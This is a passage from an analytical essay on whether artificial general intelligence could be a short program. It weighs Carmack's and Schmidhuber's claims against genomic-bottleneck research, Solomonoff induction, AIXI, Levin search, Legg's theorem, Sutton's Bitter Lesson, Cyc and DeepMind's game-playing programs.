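The larger reduction may come from counting only the learning algorithm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the genome contains both the mechanisms by which people learn and their built-in expectations and tendencies, called innate priors. Carmack's program needs the learning mechanisms, but perhaps not priors such as a fear of snakes.

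*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Different species of deer mouse dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs burrows like those of its biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea and that human babies respond to face-like objects before they are born.

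Natural selection favours animals that are born with most of their abilities. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults, one of which starts life at 98 per cent of its adult ability while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will usually win, because more of its young survive that month. AI developers don't face this pressure, because a program can be useless during months of training and still survive. A large part of the brain's DNA may therefore be unnecessary for AGI. If learning mechanisms make up only 3 per cent of the 40 megabytes, they take up 1.2 megabytes, the same size as Carmack's 30,000 lines.

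No one has measured that percentage. The repetition in the cortex suggests that a single learning mechanism may serve many purposes, and Zador notes that there is no evidence of a fundamental principle in the human brain that is absent from the mouse's. Carmack similarly said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than many people like to think. But Kurzweil told Partisan Review that the brain consists of hundreds of regions with different neurons, wiring and principles of operation. If learning depends on many of those differences, half a dozen insights will not be enough.

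Learning and innate behaviour also may not be so easy to separate. Zador's main point is that innate wiring allows animals to learn quickly. When young rats first explore outside the nest, they already form place cells, neurons that become active in a particular location. The ability to map a space is innate, but rats have to learn the map of each particular place. Similarly, people seem to have innate circuits for faces but learn which face belongs to whom. If a programmer leaves out this preparation to keep the code short, the system will have to acquire it from data. That may be a worthwhile trade, but then the human genome is no longer an example of the program Carmack has in mind, because those extra megabytes help people learn.

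### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the human cortex has about ten billion neurons and that a list of their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so the list would be more than 100,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* reaches a similar conclusion from a lower estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons. It infers that much of the brain's functional organisation must differ from one person to the next. Zador calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome can carry a wiring plan only if the plan is compressed into rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which describes a grid of any size.

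Zador suggested that the bottleneck might even be an advantage, because rules that fit through it would have to capture what is generally useful. He tested the idea on artificial networks with Shuvaev and other colleagues. They used a small network, called the genomic network, to generate the weights of a much larger network that performs a task. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generates all of the large network's weights.

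The researchers trained both networks in alternation. They first trained the large network on its task for several steps, and then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. It could do this only approximately, because it was too small to memorise them. They put its approximation back into the large network, trained that a little more, and repeated the cycle. The aim was a large network that worked as soon as the genomic network had generated it, with no further training. In symbols, they wanted to make

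J = E₀ + γH

as small as possible, where E₀ is the large network's error before it has learned anything, H is the complexity of the genomic network, and γ sets how much complexity matters compared with error. In practice they chose a size for the genomic network and minimised the error at that size.

They tried handwritten digits first and then the CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after ordinary full training |
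|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy before training fell to that level, so the genomic network had passed on the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes.

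These results support one part of Carmack's argument, that a short description can produce a large working network. However, the genomic network gave the large networks a skill without making them learn faster. On CIFAR-10, they started at a higher level, then improved at the same rate as a randomly initialised network would from that level. A network prepared for digits was slightly slower than an unprepared one at learning to recognise clothing. The best evidence of a more general benefit came when the researchers moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. Using the genomic network to generate only the first two layers led to faster learning than copying those layers directly from a trained network, but transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

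The compression ratios also give a rough idea of how much code innate skills take. The genomic networks for CIFAR-10 had about 15,000 weights in total. At four bytes each, that is 60 kilobytes, or about 1,500 lines of code, for a moderate ability to sort small pictures into ten classes. A program of 30,000 lines would have room for about twenty such abilities. Lower precision or shared structure would make room for more, but a program as short as Carmack's would still have to learn nearly all of its skills.

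Later work extends the method to other kinds of network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a version that stores a range of likely values for each connection and then draws the actual value at random, which resembles Kurzweil's 2002 account of the brain's wiring. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied a bottleneck to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed signals back to one another and so can retain information over time. The networks performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, one of which was telling whether a count was odd or even, and their weights were far more compressible. The paper suggests that the complexity a network needs may depend only partly on the difficulty of its task. Telling odd from even already takes only a few characters of code, however, so this finding would need to hold for harder tasks to support the claim that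 artificial general intelligence will be a short program.

A closer test of Carmack's idea would compress a way of learning instead of a finished skill. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) does this by evolving plasticity rules, which determine how connections change with experience, with the aim of keeping them simple compared with the network they adjust. Such rules are much closer to a short core program that trains a large network. The human genome shows that evolution found some combination of learning rules and innate wiring that fits into 775 megabytes, but we can't infer from its length alone how small the learning rules would be without the wiring.

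## Does mathematical theory show that a general learner can be short?

Schmidhuber bases his case for a short program on mathematics, not on the genome. In the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him why he expected AGI to be simple, and Schmidhuber answered that the asymptotically optimal ways of solving problems are "just a few lines of code". A method is asymptotically optimal if, as problems get larger, its running time grows no faster than that of the best possible method, apart from fixed constants. Such methods exist, and they are about as short as he said. They search through every possible program or every possible proof, which takes little code but an enormous amount of time.

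### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a sequence begins with a hundred 1s. Almost anyone would predict another 1, although the sequence could continue in any way at all. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general rule for such predictions, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every program that prints the data so far as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted mixture. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, gives the total weight of a string x as

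M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. If "print 1 forever" takes 20 bits and "print a hundred 1s, then 0s forever" takes 35, the first program has 2^15, or about 33,000, times the weight of the second. The longer program stays in the mixture because it may turn out to be right. The method also works with noisy data. In the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter, who worked on this theory in Schmidhuber's laboratory, gave the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After enough flips, Solomonoff induction gives heads a probability of 60 per cent.

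The theory also limits how much data the method needs. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a bound for a version in which the predictor also acts. The expected squared errors in its probabilities, summed over all time, total at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, this limit is about 693, however long the sequence continues. The errors must therefore shrink toward zero, and they do so sooner when the process is simple.

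### AIXI

Hutter combined this way of predicting with a rule for choosing actions. He called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its action at step t is

aₜ* = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which

U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the step. The agent looks m steps ahead. U is a universal computer, and each program q is a guess about how the world works. Given the agent's actions, q prints the observations and rewards that would follow.

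The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to the programs that match everything the agent has experienced so far and also produce one particular future. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. Each Σ further left sums over the world's possible responses, and each max picks the best action at that point, because the agent will be free to choose when it gets there. The "arg max" selects the action with the highest total, and the agent performs it.

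For example, suppose an agent has pressed a left-hand button ten times, for a reward of 1 each time, and has never pressed the right-hand one. Suppose also that only two programs matter, with equal weight. In the first, the right-hand button gives a reward of 0 each time, and in the second it gives 5. With eleven steps left, pressing left every time gives a total reward of 11. If the agent tries the right-hand button once and then uses whichever is better, it gets 10 in the first case and 55 in the second, an average of 32.5. AIXI therefore tries the right-hand button without a separate instruction to explore.

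Hutter told Fridman that intelligence can be described in "one single equation", and AIXI is his candidate. But no program can compute the equation exactly. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more. No general method can determine whether a program that hasn't yet printed a match ever will. A computer can keep adding the weights of the programs that have matched so far, but it can never determine how much weight is still missing.

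No computer program can carry out Solomonoff induction, however clever its method of calculation. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows this with a short argument. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and print the opposite of each bit it predicts. The second program generates a computable sequence, and the first gets every bit of it wrong. Solomonoff induction eventually predicts every computable sequence well, so the first program can't be carrying it out. No program can carry out AIXI either, because AIXI includes Solomonoff induction.

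Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour, not as an algorithm. The equation shows that the goal is easy to state, but not how much code a computer would need to approximate it.

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per turn. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), AIXItl is superior to any other agent within the same limits, but its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. Carmack's 30,000 lines come to 9.6 million bits. If a program of that length could be an AGI, AIXItl would be a much shorter program that did at least as well, but it would need about 2^9,600,000 times as much computing, a factor with nearly 2.9 million digits.

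### Levin search

Leonid Levin published a computable search method in 1973. It applies to problems for which a computer can check an answer quickly. Factoring a large number is one example, because multiplying the factors together shows whether they are right. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, gives the method in a few lines, which amount to this:

1. Set a time budget T of one step.
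2. Try every program, giving a program of L bits at most T × 2^(−L) steps to produce an answer and have it checked.
3. If an answer passes, stop. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

A program of 3 bits gets an eighth of the budget, and a program of 10 bits gets 1/1,024. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, provided that no program is the beginning of another. A full implementation also needs an interpreter for the language it searches in, but an interpreter for a minimal language fits on a page, so Levin search is still a short program.

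Suppose the solution is a program of L bits that needs s steps, including the check. The program can finish once T reaches about s × 2^L, so the whole search takes roughly that many steps. Repeating the earlier rounds and overshooting on the last one can multiply this number by up to about four.

With s = 1,000 and L = 30, the search takes about 1.1 × 10^12 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish in about 18 minutes, or a little over an hour at worst. With L = 300, the search takes about 2 × 10^93 steps, and the same computer would need more than 10^76 years. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were such a computer and they shared the work, they would finish in about six hours. If the solution were five characters longer, at 340 bits, they would need about 700 million years.

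At 320 bits to a line, a 300-bit program is slightly less than one line of code. Levin search is only a few lines long, but it can't find even one line of arbitrary code in a practical amount of time. Its guarantee still holds because the factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and theorists ignore constant factors when they compare growth rates. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's joke about this, "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite," and calls Levin's method, along with a later one by Hutter, an academic exercise.

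The length L depends on the programming language, so a language with suitable commands makes the search faster. Schmidhuber used this in his system OOPS, which keeps the programs that solved earlier tasks and lets later programs copy and edit them. OOPS uses half its search time to extend the most recent successful program and the other half to try new ones. He first trained it on 30 easy tasks, each of which was to print some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. This took about 0.3 days on an ordinary PC. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, for every number of discs up to 30. The 30-disc puzzle takes more than a billion moves.

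OOPS used what it had learned from the easy tasks to search for the harder program about a thousand times faster. Since 2^10 is 1,024, this speedup is equivalent to making the solution only about ten bits shorter. Schmidhuber had also given OOPS some commands designed for the puzzle. The experiment shows that a good language and a good curriculum can make program search useful on a small problem, but finding a learning program of thousands of lines this way would require a far larger speedup.

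### Hutter's fastest algorithm and the Gödel machine

Levin search multiplies the running time of the best program by a huge constant. Hutter found a way to replace most of this factor with a huge added term. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes his main idea as searching through proofs instead of programs. His algorithm starts with a formal specification of the problem, or a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes at once. The first uses 10 per cent of the computing time to search all possible proofs for ones showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit. The second uses another 10 per cent to calculate those limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

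For any input x, the total time is at most

5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit of the best program and s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants d and c depend on the program but not on the input. For most practical problems s(x) is small, so on large enough inputs the algorithm is only about five times slower than the best program with a proof. This holds even if nobody has discovered that program yet.

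The obstacle is the constant c, which is about 40 × 2^(ℓ+1) multiplied by a term of the order of ℓ² if the proof is ℓ bits long. Schmidhuber told Fridman to imagine an unknown method that finds the shortest route through n cities in n^5 steps. Hutter's algorithm would take at most five times as many steps, plus c. If the proof took only 1,000 bits, about three lines of text, c would be more than 10^300 steps, and the number of cities would have to exceed 10^60 before the n^5 term became larger than c. Schmidhuber accepted that this overhead makes the universal methods impractical for the problems people have. He said this was why he also worked on recurrent neural networks, which have no proof of optimality.

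Hutter proves that for any well-defined problem, one program is both nearly as short as possible and asymptotically about as fast as possible, among programs with the necessary proofs. This favours short programs more than anything else in the theory, because it means that a program need not be long to be asymptotically fast. To construct the program, he puts the shortest program that provably solves the problem inside his algorithm, which adds a fixed number of instructions. Using a longer program then saves at most a finite number of steps.

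But that finite number can be more steps than any computer will ever perform. A longer program may be worth having because it already contains something the short one would have to search for. Hutter's result also requires an exact specification of the problem, and he says it doesn't help with poorly specified ones. No one has formally specified the job of Carmack's universal remote worker.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proof search to rewrite its own code. *Gödel Machines* describes an initial program that contains axioms about the machine's hardware, code and goal, along with a procedure that searches for proofs. When the machine finds a proof that a rewrite would be useful, it makes the change. It can even replace the proof searcher. The proof has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to look for others, so the machine doesn't settle for a minor improvement when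 it can prove that waiting is better.

This machine is the closest formal counterpart to the "continually self-improving system" that Schmidhuber said would take ten lines. The axioms about the hardware alone would probably take more than that. More importantly, the machine never makes a useful change that it can't prove useful, and it may have to search impractically long for its first proof.

### What a computable approximation learned

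Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI and runs on an ordinary workstation. They had to replace both halves of Hutter's equation. For planning, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more effort on the promising ones. It samples from a few hundred to 25,000 futures per turn, depending on the problem. For learning, it replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits.

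The learning half uses an algorithm called context tree weighting. At each point in the tree, the algorithm averages the prediction from the bits it has already looked at with the prediction from looking one bit further back. This lets it combine an enormous number of trees without listing them. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same work, notes that the weighting penalises large trees. The algorithm therefore keeps the preference for simple explanations from Solomonoff's theory, but applies it to a much narrower range of explanations.

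Veness and colleagues tested the program on eight small problems, and it performed close to the best possible level on all of them. The program received only a stream of bits, without rules or descriptions, but the researchers set its memory length and planning depth separately for each problem. The table shows what it needed on five of the problems.

| Problem | What the program had to learn | Turns of experience | Search time per turn |
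|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Find cheese when several places look the same | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit a habit of the opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | Bet well in a game with three cards | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

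The program also played a version of Pac-Man in a 17-by-17 maze. It could see only nearby walls and food, and any ghosts in a direct line. The game had about 10^60 possible states. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it was still improving with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

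Its short memory may explain part of this. Each turn of Pac-Man took 26 bits to record and the trees used at most the previous 96 bits, so predictions depended on fewer than four complete turns. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real-world images or sound. Patterns in such data would require very large trees, and the program would need a prohibitive amount of experience to learn them.

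MC-AIXI shows that the theory can lead to a working general learner, at least for small worlds. But it became practical by giving up most of AIXI's generality. AIXI can eventually learn any computable pattern, while MC-AIXI learns only those that depend on a short stretch of the recent past. A program that learns more kinds of patterns would need a better class of explanations, and there is no way to tell from AIXI's equation which class to choose or how much code it will take.

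### Legg's argument that powerful predictors must be long

A result in the same body of theory seems to count against short programs. Legg asked whether a computer program could be both short and a very general predictor. His standard for learning was generous. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it gets every further bit right, however much time, memory and data it needs.

Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses the contrary program again. Suppose the predictor is 1,000 bits long, and the instructions to run it and print the opposite bit take another 100. Together they form a 1,100-bit program that prints a sequence the predictor gets wrong at every bit, so the predictor can't learn all sequences of complexity up to 1,100. In general, n can exceed the predictor's length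 by only a small constant, so "very powerful" predictors have to be long.

The theorem doesn't rule out an AGI program of about a megabyte (eight million bits). Such a program might still learn every sequence with a description of up to about eight million bits. To use the theorem against Carmack, one would have to show that an AGI must learn every sequence of some higher complexity. People almost certainly can't learn all of those sequences. If a computer could simulate someone's guesses, the same trick would produce a sequence that this person always got wrong, and we wouldn't conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

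Schmidhuber's ten lines come to only about 3,200 bits, which seems to make them more vulnerable, but a program of that length can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that repeats the same random string of a trillion bits forever has a complexity of about a trillion bits. A few lines of code that look for repetition will still predict it perfectly after the string has repeated often enough. Legg's theorem limits the range of patterns that a program is guaranteed to learn, not how much a short program can learn from data.

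The sequences that require a long predictor are very unusual. Legg describes a short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, generates the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. Any sequence it fails to learn must keep exceeding this limit, which is about 10^90 steps by the 300th symbol, so no physical computer could generate such a sequence for long. If the patterns that an AGI has to learn come from processes that a computer could simulate at reasonable speed, the theorem gives no reason to expect a long program.

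However, the short predictor is useless in practice. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. For n = 300, this could take a total of about 10^181 steps. Legg recognised that such a search makes the problem trivial if only the sequences have a time limit. A realistic theory would have to limit the predictor's time as well, which he expected to be much harder to analyse. He showed that a similar bound holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. On a measure that combines length and running time, a very powerful predictor would have to be long, slow or both, but the bound doesn't show how much of its complexity has to come from length.

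Legg also proved that, once n is large enough, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such programs exist. For reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, he put the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or about three lines of code. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment rather than theory.

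### Short in principle, unknown in practice

Chess illustrates the difference between the two questions. A perfect chess program needs only the rules and a short procedure that follows every possible game to its end. It would fit on a few pages, but no computer could finish the calculation for the opening move. Practical chess programs avoid most of that search by using judgements about positions, which programmers either write into the code or obtain through training. The length of the perfect program does not indicate how much code a good practical one needs.

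The theory of general learners shows that a short program can be extremely general if it has unlimited computing time. When time is realistically limited, the theory's results give no reason to expect a program of 30,000 lines rather than 3,000 or 30 million. Schmidhuber told Fridman that a theory of practical problem solving might need only "a few little tiny twists" on existing methods. He may be right, but no theorem supports that yet.

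Schmidhuber's second reason for expecting a short program, he told Fridman, was that the most successful recurrent neural networks take only five lines of pseudocode. He acknowledged that there is very little theory behind them, and that the five lines rely on matrix multiplication, calculus and other ideas that people had already worked out. This argument is based on what has worked in practice, so the evidence for it has to come from the record of AI research and the code of existing systems.

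## Does the history of AI favour short general methods over large hand-built systems?

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the successes of deep learning had come from "a handful of relatively simple ideas" that made perfect sense to him once he had studied them. Meanwhile, companies had thousands of programmers adding abilities to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. He called stitching those abilities together "throw-away programming" that would not lead to an agent that can learn any task. By the 1990s, a computer could beat the world chess champion, but none could tell a cat from a dog. In his view, AI had lost decades to the idea that intelligence is mainly the manipulation of symbols.

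The number of ideas needed may be larger than a handful suggests. When Carmack was learning the field, he asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list. Sutskever gave him about 40 papers and said they covered 90 per cent of what mattered. Those papers contain more ideas than would fit on a few envelopes, though still very few for a whole science. The forecast about voice assistants has come partly true. Amazon's Alexa+, released in 2025, uses large language models to interpret requests, but programmers still have to connect it to calendars, shops and light switches.

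### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the general form of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), four years before Amii announced his partnership with Carmack. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power will stay the same, in which case adding knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that can't.

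Sutton gave four examples:

- **Chess.** IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game objected that people don't play that way.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years using knowledge of the game to avoid search. Search finally succeeded about 20 years after it had in chess, this time with the help of learning from self-play.
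- **Speech.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that used much more computation won.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks replaced them with little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image.

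Sutton saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps at first and is satisfying to do, but later stops helping and even slows progress. The breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning. He concluded that the contents of minds, including ideas about space, objects and other agents, are too complex to write down, so programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

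Sutton did not say how long those methods would be. His lesson supports a short program only if a method for finding knowledge is much simpler than the knowledge it finds, which is plausible but a further assumption. His chess example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because Deep Blue's designers gave it thousands of hand-made features for judging positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. A better example came in 2024, when Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten rules that their program, one of the strongest in chess, used for judging positions and left this to a neural network.

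All four examples are also successes for general methods. General methods have failed too, and one of those failures led to the largest attempt to write knowledge down by hand.

### Cyc

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM that was meant to discover mathematics by itself. It began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for deciding which ideas were worth pursuing. AM rediscovered prime numbers, among other concepts, and then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but the same thing happened. He decided that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much on its own.

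In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project in which staff would type in the common sense that people take for granted, using a logical language that a computer can reason with. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He thought that even children's books were unlikely to state such facts, and that Cyc would need about a million of them.

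The work was slow because every fact has exceptions. Cyc once inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue. It had a rule that bronze is still bronze when liquid, but nobody had entered the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

A second difficulty was reasoning with the facts. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that if a logical language can express anything people say in English, a general program for drawing conclusions from it runs much too slowly. Lenat's team therefore wrote reasoning programs for particular kinds of problem. Cyc had two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general one slowed Cyc down, and the team turned it off in 2010. In this part of the system, a large collection of specialised code worked better than a short general method.

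In about 1990, Lenat expected Cyc to know enough by 1995 to learn the rest by reading. An estimate from the same period put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. By 2001 he was hoping for 100 million by 2007. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and judges that the project failed. Thirty million is roughly Carmack's estimate of the number of lines of code in the Chrome browser, and a thousand times the length of a 30,000-line program, which would be within his range for AGI.

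Cyc did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that found patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system explained its choices step by step. Lenat later said that 95 per cent of the assertions this system used were already in Cyc, so much of the general knowledge was reusable. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company lukewarm, possibly because Cyc was closed.

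Cyc grew to about three times the size that it was estimated early on to need before it could learn by itself, but it did not start doing so. This is good evidence against typing in logical statements as a route to AGI, although one secretive project can't rule out every version of the idea. The result is much weaker evidence against the view that intelligence requires a great deal of knowledge.

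The economist Robin Hanson defended that view in a 2008 blog post, *I Heart CYC*. He concluded from Lenat's work that people overrate the importance of a system's architecture, and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He argued that capability comes from accumulating a lot of useful content, which a few insights cannot replace. Lenat and Marcus similarly argue that a robot of 2023 might need an enormous number of accidents to learn to clean a hotel room, whereas a person needs only modest experience because they already know so much. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram agreed with Lenat, writing in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that a useful AI must somehow have a lot of knowledge of the world built in.

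Carmack can accept most of this, because content doesn't have to be code. Hanson's argument counts against his estimate only if a program can't start learning the content until someone has written much of it in. Large language models suggest that it can, since they start training from random weights and end up able to answer many questions about everyday life. Authors may never write that people have to be awake to eat, but they write as though it were true, and a model can learn the pattern. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT described Romeo's suicide and then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. That was a real gap in 2023, but it is a poor guide to what later models can do.

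Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had a different reason to expect a large program. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he described the mind as many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone, and attributed its power to their diversity rather than to any single principle. Cyc's 1,100 reasoning programs roughly fit this description. If programmers have to design each agent, they will need far more than Carmack's half-dozen insights.

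But training can also produce specialised parts. Researchers have found small circuits in language models that do particular jobs, such as detecting that a phrase has appeared before and predicting that it will continue the same way. Nobody programmed those circuits individually. Minsky could therefore be right that a finished mind has specialised parts, even if Carmack is right that the program that produces it will be short. We don't yet know whether training can produce every kind of part that a general intelligence needs.

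### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that relied on less and less human knowledge. For the first, AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from their games, then improved it through self-play. Programmers also gave the network facts about each position, such as whether a player could capture stones with a ladder, a common zigzag chase. During a game, AlphaGo searched possible continuations, using this network to suggest moves and a second to judge positions.

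AlphaGo Zero used no human games and began by playing random moves. In each position, a search guided by its neural network found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to choose moves more like those the search chose and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, and this cycle repeated over millions of games.

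| Program | Human knowledge removed | What programmers still supplied | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Starting point | Human games, hand-made features, rules, search | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made features | Rules, symmetry of the board, search | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetry and most tuning for Go | Rules, search | Beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, and leading chess and shogi programs |
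| MuZero (2019) | Rules for looking ahead | Legal moves in the current position, results, search | Equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go |

In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind compared two networks of the same kind, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within a day. This fits Sutton's account closely, because the human knowledge helped in the short run and then held the program back.

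However, the program's design had changed too. The paper reports that a newer network design added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 means winning about three games in four. Merging the two networks into one added about another 600. Search added even more, as the full program rated 5,185 but its network without search rated only 3,055. People thought of all three improvements, so the program still needed good design after knowledge about Go was removed. But the improvements are general ideas about learning and search, and none of them takes much code to express.

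Removing knowledge doesn't always shorten a program, either. MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules, so it needed extra parts to encode a position and predict the effects of a move. The rules of Go take very little code, so a program that only plays Go would probably be simpler with the rules written in. The extra parts are worthwhile because the same program can also play games whose rules are hard to code. DeepMind tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games as well, and it set a new record for average performance.

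The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, that programs such as AlphaZero were not really blank slates. Their designers had built in tree search and convolution, which suits a board where the same pattern can occur anywhere. Marcus thought a general system would need more innate structure and proposed ten elements, including ways to represent objects, cause and effect, and individuals that persist over time.

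Marcus is right that the programs had innate structure, but his proposal is compatible with a fairly short program. If each of his ten elements took 3,000 lines, the total would be 30,000, which is within Carmack's range. Marcus disagrees more with Sutton, who said that programmers should not build in ideas such as objects and space. The proposal would count against Carmack if elements such as cause and effect turned out to need as many special cases as Cyc's common sense did.

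Board games also suit general methods unusually well, because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a computer can easily play millions of practice games. A remote worker's job has no score like a game's. Even video games require some human help. Carmack pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Atari-playing systems still relied on a reward function that somebody had written for each game.

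Human knowledge is still useful when computation is limited. KataGo, a program released by David Wu in 2019, learns Go through self-play but also uses some features specific to the game. Wu reported that it needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. General improvements produced much of the reduction, and knowledge of Go produced some of the rest. Leaving that knowledge out would make the code shorter, but a programmer with limited computation might keep it.

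### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that machine learning had moved human ingenuity to other places, including the design of the network, instead of replacing it. Designers use convolution so that a network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks wrote that learning this from data would take many times more computation. He added that for most problems a person still had to design a suitable network and training procedure.

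Later research on convolution supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and has much less of convolution's structure built in. It did worse than convolutional networks when the training set was relatively small, but overtook them when trained on up to 300 million images. Computation and data replaced the designer's knowledge, as Sutton would predict, but it took large amounts of both, as Brooks had warned. The choice between the two designs hardly affects the length of the program, since both are short.

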